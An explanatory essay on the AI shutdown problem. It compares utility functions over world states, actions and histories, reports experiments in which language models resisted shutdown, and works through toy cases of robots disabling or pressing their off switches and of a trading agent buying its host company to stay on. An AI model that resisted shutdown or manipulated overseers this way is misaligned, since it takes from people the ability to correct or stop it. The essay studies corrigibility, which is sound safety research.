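# Utility functions over actions as a proposal for the shutdown problem, and their limits

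## The shutdown problem and what a utility function can score

The shutdown problem is how to design a useful artificial agent that shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor causes that instruction. An agent is any system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, from a program that moves a marker around a grid to a language model that runs commands on a computer. Researchers usually describe the goal with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing that might happen, with larger numbers for what the agent ranks higher. In the usual examples, the numbers are assigned to results, such as coffee on a desk. One family of proposals instead assigns them to the agent's actions, for example by subtracting points for touching the off switch or by judging each action as if the agent stopped right after it.

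Experimenters have begun to look for the shutdown problem in working systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. A plain instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad is wary of reading much into this because it is one study of one harmless task, and because a team at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to comply. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a broader test that inserts a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work. One reason agents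 give for not complying is that they put the task first. The theory predicts resistance for the same reason, but it concerns agents that maximise a utility function, and how well that describes a language model is an open question.

### A game with one button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the shutdown problem as a three-step game simple enough to calculate with. First, the agent takes one action from a finite list. Then the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes a second action, which may or may not amount to shutting down. For each possible first action, the agent has a probability that the programmers will then press the button. The problem arises because the agent can choose its first action for its effect on that probability.

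The programmers begin with two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, describes the work they want done, and they suspect it of containing mistakes, or they would not need a button. The shutdown one, U_S, rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function that meets five conditions, which in plain words are these:

1. If the programmers press the button, the agent has reason to shut down.
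2. The agent has no reason to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no reason to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. If the agent builds a successor, meaning another agent or program that can go on running after it stops, it has reason to build one that obeys shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise the agent pursues the normal utility function.

A programmer can make a weak program shut down by writing "halt on button press" into its code. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains why this fails for an agent that can rewrite itself. If the agent is still searching for ways to make paperclips and understands its own code, it will work out that the halting routine would lead to fewer paperclips and delete the routine. The routine will last only if the agent's utility function ranks shutting down above carrying on once somebody has pressed the button.

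Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown from the list, because he does not assume it is bad for an agent to invite shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Soares and colleagues were worried about a worse case, in which an agent that strongly wants its shutdown button pressed but cannot reach it might do harm on purpose so that the programmers press it. An agent with a general preference for being shut down could do this even when there is no emergency, which seems a good reason to keep the ban.

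### Why an agent disables its switch, or presses it

The agents in this literature choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the standard theory, in which a utility function assigns numbers to consequences and a probability function assigns numbers between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible consequences, each multiplied by its probability. For example, an act with an 80% chance of a consequence worth 10 and a 20% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 8. The agent would choose this act over a guaranteed 7, but not over a guaranteed 9.

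Suppose a robot values only fetched coffee. The example goes back to a remark by Stuart Russell, which *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". For illustration, say hot coffee is worth 10, lukewarm coffee 9 and no coffee 0, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will press the robot's off switch before the coffee arrives. The robot can set off at once, or it can first spend a minute disabling the switch, which guarantees that the coffee will arrive, but lukewarm.

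Setting off at once has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Disabling the switch first has an expected utility of 9, so the robot disables the switch. It does this without a survival instinct. Its utility function gives being off a score of 0 because a robot that is off fetches no coffee, not because being off is bad in itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point against commentators who had argued that an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programmed self-preservation into it.

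The obvious fix is to give the robot some reward *c*, instead of 0, for shutting down after its switch is pressed. Suppose the robot also has a third option, which is to press the switch itself straight away.

| First action | *c* = 0 | *c* = 7 | *c* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone and fetch coffee | 8 | 9.4 | 10.4 |
| Disable the switch, then fetch coffee | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Press the switch | 0 | 7 | 12 |

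With no reward, the robot disables the switch. With a reward from 5 to 10, it leaves the switch alone. With a reward of 12, it presses the switch and nobody gets coffee.

Soares and colleagues proved the general version. Take any action that costs the agent something by the normal utility function but lowers the chance of a press. There is always a shutdown reward low enough to make that action worth taking over the default. The mirror image holds for costly actions that raise the chance of a press, if the reward is high enough. Their proof gives a value for the lower threshold:

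$$\zeta = v_{\text{tamper}} - \frac{p \cdot \chi}{\delta}$$

Here $v_{\text{tamper}}$ is the agent's utility if it tampers and no press comes, $p$ is the chance of no press if it does not tamper, $\chi$ is the utility lost by tampering, and $\delta$ is how much tampering adds to the chance of no press. For the coffee robot, the formula gives 9 − (0.8 × 1)/0.2 = 5, the bottom of the band.

A reward of 7 works for this robot on this errand, but the range of workable rewards narrows when the robot loses less utility by tampering with the switch. If a cleverer robot loses only 0.1 by disabling it, instead of 1, the lower threshold rises from 5 to 9.5, and the programmers have to set the reward between 9.5 and 10. Soares and colleagues suggest setting the reward equal to the most the agent could get without a press, which here is 10. The robot is then indifferent between pressing the switch and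 fetching the coffee.

The robot's prospects can also change. Suppose the kitchen turns out to have much better coffee, worth 20 hot and 19 lukewarm. With the reward still at 10, leaving the switch alone is worth 18 and disabling it is worth 19, so the robot goes back to disabling it. If only instant coffee is left, worth 3, the robot presses its own switch. Utility indifference, a method that Stuart Armstrong proposed, adjusts the reward as the prospects change but introduces some new faults. Elliott Thornley has since derived the same two-sided result from general assumptions about an agent's preferences, without relying on particular numbers.

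Thorstad objects that an agent, unlike the coffee robot, may have many final goals, some of which could conflict with staying on. A robot that also gave weight to people's wishes might leave its switch alone. Even if survival helps with one goal, it may not be the best choice given all of them. Thorstad is right that the argument needs a premise about what the agent values. But anyone who wants to build such a robot still has to say which values would make it leave its switch alone and how to write them down.

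Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a robot that aims at whatever is good for a particular human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. Suppose the robot thinks an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 4. If she can tell which case is real and presses the off switch only in the bad one, waiting has an expected value of 8. The robot benefits from leaving her the switch because her pressing it is evidence that the action is bad.

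The result depends on both of its premises. A robot that is certain what the human wants gains nothing from waiting, and one that thinks she might press the switch by mistake can do better by acting without waiting for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the car to offer the child an off switch. Soares and colleagues had already raised a different difficulty, which is that an agent's uncertainty covers only the questions its programmers thought to leave open. If they told it to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whatever that turns out to consist in, it would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

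### Tampering and tripwires

Tampering is any action that an agent takes in order to change the chance that the button gets pressed, so disabling the switch and pressing it both count. The agent's purpose is part of this definition. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes extra care to make sure a new subagent will obey shutdown commands. This takes effort, as the robot's minute with the switch does, and it may well make a press less likely by reassuring the programmers, yet nobody would call it manipulation. A rule against tampering therefore has to test for more than whether an action changes the chance of a press.

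A tripwire is a condition that, once met, shuts the agent down or changes how it is scored, without anyone having to press a button. The forum LessWrong, which hosts much of this debate, defines the term more narrowly in its entry *Tripwire*, as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment and shuts the system down automatically. In Nick Bostrom's version, which *Superintelligence 13* summarises, the operators test the system without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some boundary. An agent that knows about a tripwire can disarm it or set it off, just as it could tamper with a button.

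Some proposals deliberately put the agent in the right-hand column of the table. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose AIs whose only final goal is being shut down, partly because such systems would act as tripwires for dangerous capabilities. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) compares the arrangement to a pressure valve, because the system brings about its own shutdown once it becomes intelligent enough in the relevant way. He also warns that such a system might make major changes in the world to be quite sure that its plan for getting shut down succeeds.

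### World states, actions and histories

All the repairs so far change the size of a reward, or what the agent believes about it. Another option is to change whether the utility function scores world states, actions or histories. A world state describes how things are at one time, but not how they came about. For example, the coffee is on the desk and the off switch doesn't work. An action is what the agent does at one step, such as walking to the kitchen or cutting a wire. A history is the full sequence of states or observations and the agent's actions.

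A utility function can take any of these as its input.

- $u(s)$ scores the final world state $s$. This is outcome-based utility. The coffee robot has one, with 10 for a state in which there is hot coffee on the desk.
- $u(a \mid h)$ scores an action $a$ in the situation that the history $h$ has led up to. This is action-based utility, and the number it gives to one action in one situation is an action score. A function of this kind could give −5 to cutting the wire of a working off switch and 0 to cutting the same wire when an engineer has asked for a repair.
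- $u(h)$ scores a whole history. It could give 10 for coffee at the end, less 5 for every wire cut on the way.

$u(s)$ differs from the other two kinds of function when two histories end in the same state. In one, the robot cuts the wire and fetches the coffee. In the other, a mouse has chewed through the wire overnight. $u(s)$ has to give both histories the same value, while the others can score the first one lower because the robot cut the wire. However, world states contain records. If a camera filmed the robot at the switch, the footage is part of the final state. $u(s)$ could give that state a lower value, but then the robot would have a reason to wipe the footage.

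Of the three, $u(h)$ is the most general. Any score for final states is also a score for histories, and so is the total of the action scores along the way. For tasks of finite length, a designer can also turn a utility over histories into step-by-step scores by giving zero at every step except the last, then awarding the value of the whole history. *Utility versus Reward function* shows formally that the two are equivalent when the number of steps is finite, but that some bounded utility functions have no step-by-step counterpart when it is infinite. Because $u(h)$ is so general, knowing only that an agent maximises some $u(h)$ is uninformative. Any behaviour maximises the function that gives 1 to the history it produces and 0 to all others.

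At least one earlier proposal already defined utility over actions as well as world states. Soares and colleagues write their function as $U(a_1, o, a_2)$, where the inputs are the first action, the observation and the second action, which together form a complete history of the three-step game. A commenter with the username ADifferentAnonymous made this point in the discussion of *consequentialism and corrigibility*, a post which had assumed the opposite, and suggested that preferences over future states were a simplification for thought experiments. The poster accepted the correction and promised to reword, but maintained that leading figures at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, did expect powerful agents to care purely about the long-term future. Most of the standard examples, including the coffee robot, can fairly be described as using utility over world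 states.

The simplest shutdown function in *Corrigibility* gives a high reward if the agent's second action is a shutdown and a low one otherwise. This function already scores an action in a situation, yet the agent still tampers with the button.

### How many scores the agent adds up

This is because the agent in the game plans ahead. When it picks its first action, it works out which second action it will take after each observation, what that will be worth, and how likely each observation is. Any proposed utility function for an agent with an off switch therefore raises the questions of what the function scores and how many future scores the agent adds up before it acts.

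A one-step agent picks the action with the best immediate score and ignores later ones. Such an agent is more commonly called myopic, and LessWrong's *Reduced instrumental incentives* describes counting only immediate rewards as the extreme form of short-sightedness. A far-sighted agent picks the action with the best expected total of present and future scores.

Two agents that score actions identically can still choose different first actions if one looks further ahead. Suppose a robot has ten steps. Each step spent fetching a cup of coffee scores 1, and a step spent disabling the off switch scores 0. If the robot leaves the switch alone, there is a 20% chance that somebody presses it after the first step, and the robot then fetches no more coffee. A robot that counts only the next step compares 1 with 0 and fetches coffee. A robot that counts all ten steps compares 1 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2 for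 fetching coffee first with 0 + 9 = 9 for disabling the switch first, so it disables the switch, even though its utility function contains no term for survival.

An agent can also fall between these two. Designers of learning agents commonly discount later scores by multiplying a score *n* steps away by γⁿ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the robot is a one-step agent, and at γ = 1 it is the far-sighted one just described. With the figures above, it leaves the switch alone at γ = 0.85 and disables it at γ = 0.9, so even a slightly short-sighted agent can get a higher discounted total by tampering.

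A robot that looks only one step ahead has no reason to set out for a kitchen three steps away if only the arrival of the coffee scores points, because the first step scores no more than standing still. It will go only if walking towards the kitchen also earns points, and then somebody has to decide how many points each step should earn.

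## How utility can be assigned to actions

The easiest way to decide how many points each action should earn is to find out what the agent would do anyway and give a point for that. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this recipe to argue that almost nothing follows from the bare fact that an agent maximises utility. One of his examples was a robot that does nothing but twitch. Its utility function takes the history *h* so far and a possible next action *a*:

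$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the robot's program would choose } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The robot scores 1 at every step, which is the highest score possible, so it maximises utility even though it isn't trying to bring about anything in the world. The same way of assigning utility works for a robot that disables its off switch and for one that shuts down whenever anybody asks.

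Shah was replying to a common argument that a clever advanced AI won't let others exploit inconsistencies in its preferences, so it will behave as an expected utility maximiser, and that expected utility maximisers are dangerous. The claim that it will behave this way rests on coherence arguments, which show that an agent with inconsistent preferences loses out by its own standards. Steven Byrnes, in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, retells one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, and so on. Byrnes points out that this looks foolish only if the customer cares which pizza ends up on the table. A customer who enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen is paying a few cents for that enjoyment.

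It matters whether the twitching robot uses its utility function to choose actions or just behaves in a way that fits the function. Shah had in mind something like a random number generator wired to the motors, which would do nothing to get itself repaired if it broke down. He agreed that a superintelligent robot trying to twitch as much as possible would be a threat, since it might gather resources to keep twitching. He also expected that an agent built around an explicit utility function would usually pursue goals, because such a function has to be fairly simple. One critic compared the twitching function to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Somebody has to know what the robot will do before they can work out the scores, so the scores can't guide its actions.

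The function also has to be changed before a robot that adds up its scores could use it. Suppose the twitching robot faces the same ten steps and the same 20% chance of being switched off as the coffee robot. Disabling the switch first again has the higher expected total, 9 against 8.2, so the robot stops twitching for a step and the function no longer describes its behaviour. A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction raised this problem in reply to Shah. The remedy is to give the robot 0 at every later step once it departs from its program, so that disabling the switch totals 0.

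*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) argues, against Shah, that coherence does push agents towards pursuing goals. A commenter on Shah's post suggested that this could happen because, if part of an agent pursues goals, that part will tend to get rid of the rest. Yudkowsky replied that nearly any training that grades an agent on later outcomes will weed out behaviour that goes round in circles. This is a good reason to expect such training to produce agents that care about outcomes. But it is a claim about how developers train agents, and developers who graded something else might get a different result.

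### Copying a trader except when it breaks the law

The twitching robot does no useful work, but a later forum essay on decision theory and AI risk describes an agent that scores actions and does. In its example, a reference agent, *A*, trades to maximize profit. A second agent gets 1 for doing what *A* would do in the current state and 0 for anything else. The second agent cares only about its actions, yet it makes as much money as *A*.

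The essay then adds the law:

$$U(a,s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } A\text{'s choice in } s \text{ is legal and } a \text{ copies it}\\ 1 & \text{if } A\text{'s choice in } s \text{ is illegal and } a \text{ is to make no trades}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here are three trades that *A* might choose, with invented profits.

| *A*'s choice | Profit | Legal? | Score for copying *A* | Score for making no trades |
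|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an underpriced bond | $500 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Buy shares on an insider's tip about a takeover | $40,000 | No | 0 | 1 |
| Buy control of the company that hosts the trading program, so that nobody can switch the program off | $2 million | Yes | 1 | 0 |

The second agent buys the bond and ignores the tip. It would ignore the tip even if the profit were $40 million, because the formula doesn't depend on the amount of money at stake. A $50,000 fine for insider trading would deter *A* from the $40,000 trade but not from the $40 million one.

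The second agent also makes the third trade. *A* wants to stay on because it can't make a profit while it is off, and buying the company is a legal way to stay on. The second agent values neither profit nor staying on, but it gets a point for copying *A*, so it protects itself from shutdown as thoroughly as *A* would. A designer could add another exception for trades that *A* makes to avoid shutdown, but this would require a test for *A*'s purpose, which is much harder to write than a list of banned trades.

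Copying can also go wrong when a legal trade is the first step of an illegal plan. Suppose *A* buys shares today because it plans to spread a false rumour about the company tomorrow. The second agent copies the purchase but refuses to spread the rumour, and is left holding shares that *A* would never have bought without the plan.

The essay suggests building such an agent by training the profit-maximiser first, then training a second system to imitate it except where it breaks the rules. By a rough estimate, the second training run doubles the cost. Somebody also has to build the unconstrained agent, and the essay concedes that a vastly superhuman one might kill everyone before anyone had trained the imitator. Another difficulty is that a trainer learns whether a trade made money much sooner than whether it was legal, because profits arrive daily while courts take years.

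### Whether humans remain in control

Byrnes starts from what people want when they ask for an off switch. He proposes an AI that scores each plan separately on how well it fits the ideas "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". The AI then combines the two scores, for instance by a weighted average, and picks the plan with the highest combined score.

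The goal of making paperclips can be turned into a ranking of far-future states by counting the paperclips in each. Byrnes argues that the goal of keeping people in charge can't be turned into such a ranking. If an AI took power from everybody now and handed it back in a century, the final state could be just like one in which people had been in charge all along, so the two plans would have to rank equally. He compares keeping people in charge to "going to the football game", which includes what people do on the way and during the match as well as how things stand afterwards.

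He doesn't want an AI that ignores the future, because he thinks it would be too weak to invent technologies or do original research. He hopes an AI with both kinds of preference could do these things while leaving people able to stop it. Such an AI would also have a reason not to build a disobedient successor or rewrite itself to resist shutdown, because plans to do either would score badly on human control.

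One commenter objected that the proposal was too vague to assess. If "the humans will remain in control" is a coherent idea, the commenter argued, it should be possible to write it as a utility function in a toy environment. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had tried similar things and failed, so this is probably harder than it sounds. Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to express such fuzzy ideas mathematically, though human brains evidently use them, and that he wouldn't publish a formula if he had one because it might be dangerous. He added that he had meant to rebut a claim that this line of research was doomed, not to offer a finished plan, and that he had become somewhat more sceptical of the approach.

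For a shutdown guarantee, the commenter's objection is stronger than the rebuttal. Research can continue without a formula, but nobody can check what an AI would do under a function that hasn't been written down. The commenter also asked how the two scores would combine, which matters because the weights can change which plan the AI prefers. Suppose a cautious plan scores 0.4 for paperclips and 0.9 for human control, while a ruthless one scores 1 and 0.1. With equal weights, the cautious plan scores higher overall, 0.65 to 0.55. If paperclips get 70% of the weight, the ruthless plan scores higher, 0.73 to 0.55. The designer has to choose a weight that rules out every dangerous plan the AI can think of and still leaves it willing to do some work.

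Another commenter objected that control depends on what would happen if people tried to use it. Byrnes had ranked not pressing the off switch as best, pressing it and having the AI turn off as second best, and pressing it and having the AI stay on as worst. An AI with this ranking has a reason to make sure he never presses the switch. Byrnes wants the AI to turn off because he pressed the switch, and that depends partly on cases that never occur, since a history in which nobody touches the switch is the same whether or not it would have worked.

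Byrnes replied that the concept he meant would include causes and unrealised possibilities. A score for a whole plan could include them, since a plan covers what the AI will do both if somebody presses the switch and if nobody does. But his function would then score something that contains more information than a world state, an action or a history.

Objectors also worried about the part of the AI that recognises whether a plan keeps humans in control. If the AI looks for any plan that scores well, a plan that fools the recogniser is as good as one that does keep humans in control. Byrnes answered with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. She judges plans by her own understanding of them, so she would turn down a machine that made her falsely believe she had succeeded. This deals with deliberate self-deception but not with honest mistakes about strange cases. Sally and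 a colleague might disagree about whether moving every tree and animal to another planet counts as saving the rainforest, and Byrnes accepts that an AI's idea of human control could differ from ours in the same way.

### Counting histories with and without actions

The twitching robot proves that a utility function over actions can give an agent no reason to avoid shutdown. Knowing how common such functions are would be more useful. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in environments with certain symmetries, the best behaviour for most reward functions tends to keep options open, which includes staying on. Alex Turner then compared functions that score what the agent observes with functions that also score what it does.

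For example, suppose a robot has three steps and two possible actions at each. At the first step, one action shuts the robot down, and its camera shows a blank picture from then on. The other keeps it on, and its choice at each of the two remaining steps changes the picture. This gives one possible sequence of pictures after shutting down and four after staying on. Of all the ways to assign five different utilities to these five sequences, four-fifths give the highest utility to a sequence that requires staying on.

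The utility function can also depend on the robot's actions. A robot that is off can still choose between its two actions at each step, although neither has any effect. This gives four action sequences after going off, as many as after staying on, so the highest utility is now equally likely to come from going off or staying on.

Turner's general result concerns an environment without chance in which the agent has the same number of actions at every step. Take any utility function *u* over histories of actions and observations, and any two first actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂. The variants of *u* are the functions that give out the same utilities to the histories in a different order. Then

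$$\#\{\text{variants where } a_1 \text{ is strictly better}\}=\#\{\text{variants where } a_2 \text{ is strictly better}\}$$

The proof pairs each history that begins with *a*₁ with one that begins with *a*₂ and swaps their utilities. This turns every variant that favours *a*₁ into one that favours *a*₂, and vice versa, so there are equally many of each. Turner expected much the same result when chance is involved, but he didn't prove it.

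Turner compared types of utility function using an agent that flips one pixel of a two-by-two image at each of 50 steps, and that loses all influence over the image if it flips the first pixel at the start. Among utility functions over observation histories, variants that favour keeping that influence outnumber the others by about 10²⁹ to 1. The ratio is 16 to 1 if only the final state counts, and 1 to 1 if actions count as well as observations. A comment on Byrnes's post credits Turner with finding that preferences over whole trajectories lead to more power-seeking than preferences over states. This is true when trajectories contain only observations, but including the agent's actions removes the effect.

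Chess programs provide a practical example of this mechanism. Beal and Smith studied programs that gave random values to positions, and the ones that looked further ahead beat the ones that didn't. A position with more possible continuations is more likely to lead to a high random value, so the deeper programs tended to choose positions that left their pieces free to move, which is also good strategy in chess. A program that gave a random value to each move and looked no further would not have this tendency.

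The tie in Turner's result depends on counting the choices of an agent that is off, but a real robot makes no choices when it is off. If the four action sequences after going off are counted as one, the small example returns to four against one, even though the function still scores actions.

The result also depends on letting an action's score vary with the whole preceding history. Suppose the score depends only on the action and the current state, as it does in much of reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. A robot can settle in any of four rooms or be off for good, and in each of these five states it has two possible actions, each with a fixed score. Eight of the ten scores are available only to a robot that is on. Over a long enough run, the robot will head for the highest score, and in four-fifths of the possible arrangements of the ten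 scores, that means staying on. Turner thought that his earlier theorems would extend to scores for pairs of states and actions.

Designers also don't choose utility functions at random. When a reader asked what would happen if simpler functions were more likely than complicated ones, Turner replied that a short rule can reward any action at any step, so simplicity wouldn't favour staying on either. In 2023 he added a note to the post calling its narrow claims correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, arguing that real systems don't behave optimally and that rewards in training shape a system without becoming its goal. The count is still useful against the claim that every utility maximiser must resist shutdown. But it doesn't show that any particular function is safe, since a function that gives 1 for cutting the off switch's wire and 0 for everything else is also action-based.

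### Where the scores come from

The safety of an action-based utility function depends on how its designer assigns the values, since the form alone guarantees nothing. One option is to use a list of rules. AI_WAIFU, a user of the EleutherAI Discord server, proposed a compact example in which a history is worth 0 if the agent ever disables its off switch, and otherwise is worth whatever positive value the designer gives to the final state. Adding 1 to each of the coffee robot's values makes them all positive, so disabling the switch is worth 0 and leaving it alone is worth 9. But if the robot could also talk the person out of pressing the switch without delaying the coffee, doing so would be worth 11, because the list has no rule against it. The commenter who passed the formula on noted that manipulation could still be optimal, and called the approach hacky because it only rules out the bad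 action directly.

Rules also have to describe actions, and the descriptions tend to mention results. The commenter who asked Byrnes for a toy environment also argued that an action is either a bare label, in which case swapping the labels would make preferences over actions meaningless, or a description of something that happens in the world. The first half of this argument goes too far, because a designer can fix what each label refers to. The second half is a real difficulty for rules about off switches. The same movement of a robot's arm can cut a ribbon or the wire of an off switch, so even a simple rule against cutting the wire works only if the robot can predict which of the two its movement will cut.

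Restricting the list of available actions doesn't avoid this. The finance essay describes a chess program that considers only legal moves and so never tries to hack its way out of the game. A commenter on Shah's post was less confident, arguing that evaluating a position uses memory, so a program that learned which lines of play used the most memory could end up crashing other programs on the same computer while making only legal moves. That case is hypothetical, but an evolved tic-tac-toe program did win by forcing its rivals to handle a board so large that they crashed.

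With a reference agent, the designer doesn't have to list rules, but the system copies the agent's habits too. If the agent is a profit-maximiser, the system will copy whatever legal steps that agent takes to stay switched on. Copying a person who is happy to be interrupted would be safer, but the system would do only what that person could have thought of doing. In either case, the designer also needs a reliable way to predict what the reference agent would do in situations that agent has never faced.

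The remaining source is a forecast of consequences. The designer scores each action by the expected utility of the state it will lead to, assuming that the agent goes on to act as well as it can:

$$u(a\mid h)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,u(s)\mid h,a\,]$$

Scoring each action by its forecast outcome gives a utility function over actions, but the agent will make the same choices as one that cares only about outcomes. For the original coffee robot, leaving the switch alone scores 8 and disabling it scores 9. Even a one-step agent will therefore disable the switch, because the scores already take later consequences into account. A human overseer who awards the points will usually forecast outcomes too, but then the agent's score depends on what the overseer expects and approves of.

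## Penalising the act of tampering with the button

A designer can take points off for tampering itself, instead of scoring actions by their forecast outcomes. The coffee robot would then lose, say, 5 points for disabling its switch, even if nobody was going to press it. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved a theorem about agents that tamper, and it shows which assumption such a penalty removes.

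### Six premises

The agent in the theorem can Leave the button alone, try to Prevent people from pressing it, or Press it itself (Thornley calls this last option Cause). Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance of a press if it chooses Leave, no chance if it chooses Prevent, and a 100% chance if it chooses Press. It shuts down at once if the button is pressed and carries on otherwise. Its choice affects nothing else, so tampering uses up no time or resources.

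Thornley assumes six things about this agent:

1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead and judges an action by what it predicts will follow.
3. It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button. If two histories differ only in whether it chose Leave, Prevent or Press, it is indifferent between them.
4. If it is indifferent between two results, it doesn't mind which of them gets the larger share of the probability.
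5. If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
6. If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.

The theorem shows that an agent like this will reliably choose Prevent if it would rather carry on and Press if it would rather shut down. Nothing in the list requires the agent to maximise expected utility, so the result covers more agents than the theorem Soares and colleagues proved.

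The proof is short when the agent would rather carry on than shut down. By the third premise, the agent values carrying on equally after Prevent and after Leave, and the same is true of shutting down. By the fourth and fifth premises, it can treat its options as different chances of the same two results. Looking one step ahead, it sees a 100% chance of carrying on if it chooses Prevent, 90% if it chooses Leave and 0% if it chooses Press. By the sixth premise, it prefers the highest chance of carrying on, so it chooses Prevent.

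Anyone who wants an agent that leaves its button alone must give up at least one premise or build an agent with no preference about being shut down. Thornley's Second Theorem shows that such a lack of preference would be rare. For example, an agent might discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, it must prefer a long life with 3 facts to a short life with 3. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6.

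This second result assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them, in which case any slight improvement to one would make the agent prefer it. Thornley's own proposal drops completeness, so the result does not apply to it.

Most of the First Theorem's premises are hard to do without. An agent without the second wouldn't think even one step ahead, and Thornley doubts it could be useful. The sixth seems necessary for acting sensibly under uncertainty. Thornley can't see how dropping the fourth or fifth would keep an agent from tampering. Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference drops the first, but has the faults already mentioned. The remaining premise is the third, which a penalty for tampering drops directly.

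Two histories can differ only in whether the agent chose Prevent or Leave. If a utility function penalises Prevent, the history with Prevent is worth less, so the agent is no longer indifferent between the two. The proof then fails at its first step, because carrying on after Prevent is worse than carrying on after Leave. The second premise allows this penalty, since the agent looks ahead to whole histories, which include its own actions.

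The theorem doesn't apply to this agent, so it no longer predicts that the agent will tamper with the button. The agent might still do so, depending on the size of the penalty.

### How large the penalty must be

Thornley gives no formula for the penalty, but it takes only a little arithmetic to find one for an agent that maximises expected utility. Let *U* be the value to the agent of carrying on, and *V* the amount it loses if it has to shut down. Let *g* be the chance of a press if it leaves the button alone, *f* the lower chance if it tampers, and *k* the penalty. Leaving the button alone is worth *U* − *gV*, and tampering is worth *U* − *fV* − *k*. The agent leaves the button alone when

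$$k > (g-f)\,V$$

To deter tampering, the penalty has to exceed the reduction in the chance of shutdown times the value at stake. If tampering removes a 10% chance of losing a task worth 100, the penalty must be above 10. For a task worth 10,000, it must be above 1,000.

If tampering already loses the robot some utility, the penalty can be smaller by that amount. The original coffee robot gains 2 by disabling the switch, because this removes a 20% chance of losing coffee worth 10, but it loses 1 because the coffee cools in the meantime. A penalty above 1 is therefore enough. With the better coffee, worth 20 hot and 19 lukewarm, the robot gains 4 and loses 1, so the penalty has to be above 3.

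A penalty has one clear advantage over a reward for shutting down. The reward had to fall within a limited range, because a robot with too large a reward presses its own switch. With penalties, the designer can penalise Press as well as Prevent, so a larger penalty makes both less attractive. A penalty of 50 would have kept the coffee robot away from its switch in every version of the example so far.

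The weakness of this approach is that the designer has to know how much the robot could ever gain by tampering. The robot in the earlier example scores 1 for each step spent fetching coffee and faces a 20% chance of shutdown after the first step. If it has ten steps to work, it leaves the switch alone as long as the penalty is above 0.8. If it has a thousand, the penalty has to be above 198.8, even though the switch, the task and the chance of shutdown are the same.

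Thornley's Third Theorem gives a similar result without assuming expected utility. Suppose a research agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and places no value on an extra day without discoveries. It then prefers finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today and shutting down overnight. If it could stay on by spending today tampering with its off switch, it would give up the 50 facts to do so. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up, and an agent with no patience would be of little use.

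A patient agent may also be willing to sacrifice a trained dislike of tampering for its later goals. Thornley worries that the dislike could be strong enough to prevent tampering throughout training but fail in deployment, when the agent finds a chance to achieve its goals to a greater extent than ever before. By the inequality, an agent with a penalty of 50 that behaves perfectly on tasks worth up to 400 will tamper to remove a 10% risk to a task worth 600. Observers could not predict this from its record on the smaller tasks.

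### An absolute ban

Tampering can't change the chance of a press by more than 100 percentage points, so a penalty larger than anything that could be at stake is always enough to deter it. If there is no upper limit to what a task could be worth, no finite penalty is enough in every case. The designer can then ban tampering absolutely, for instance by having the agent prefer plans with a lower chance of tampering and consider the work itself only to break ties.

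The difficulty is that the chance of an action turning out to be tampering is never exactly zero. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives the reason in discussing how long an agent expects to run. An agent that gives something zero probability, and revises its beliefs in the standard way, can never come to believe it on any evidence. It would also bet everything it has against it for no gain. A competent agent will therefore give some small probability to every possible lifespan, and the same reasoning applies to tampering.

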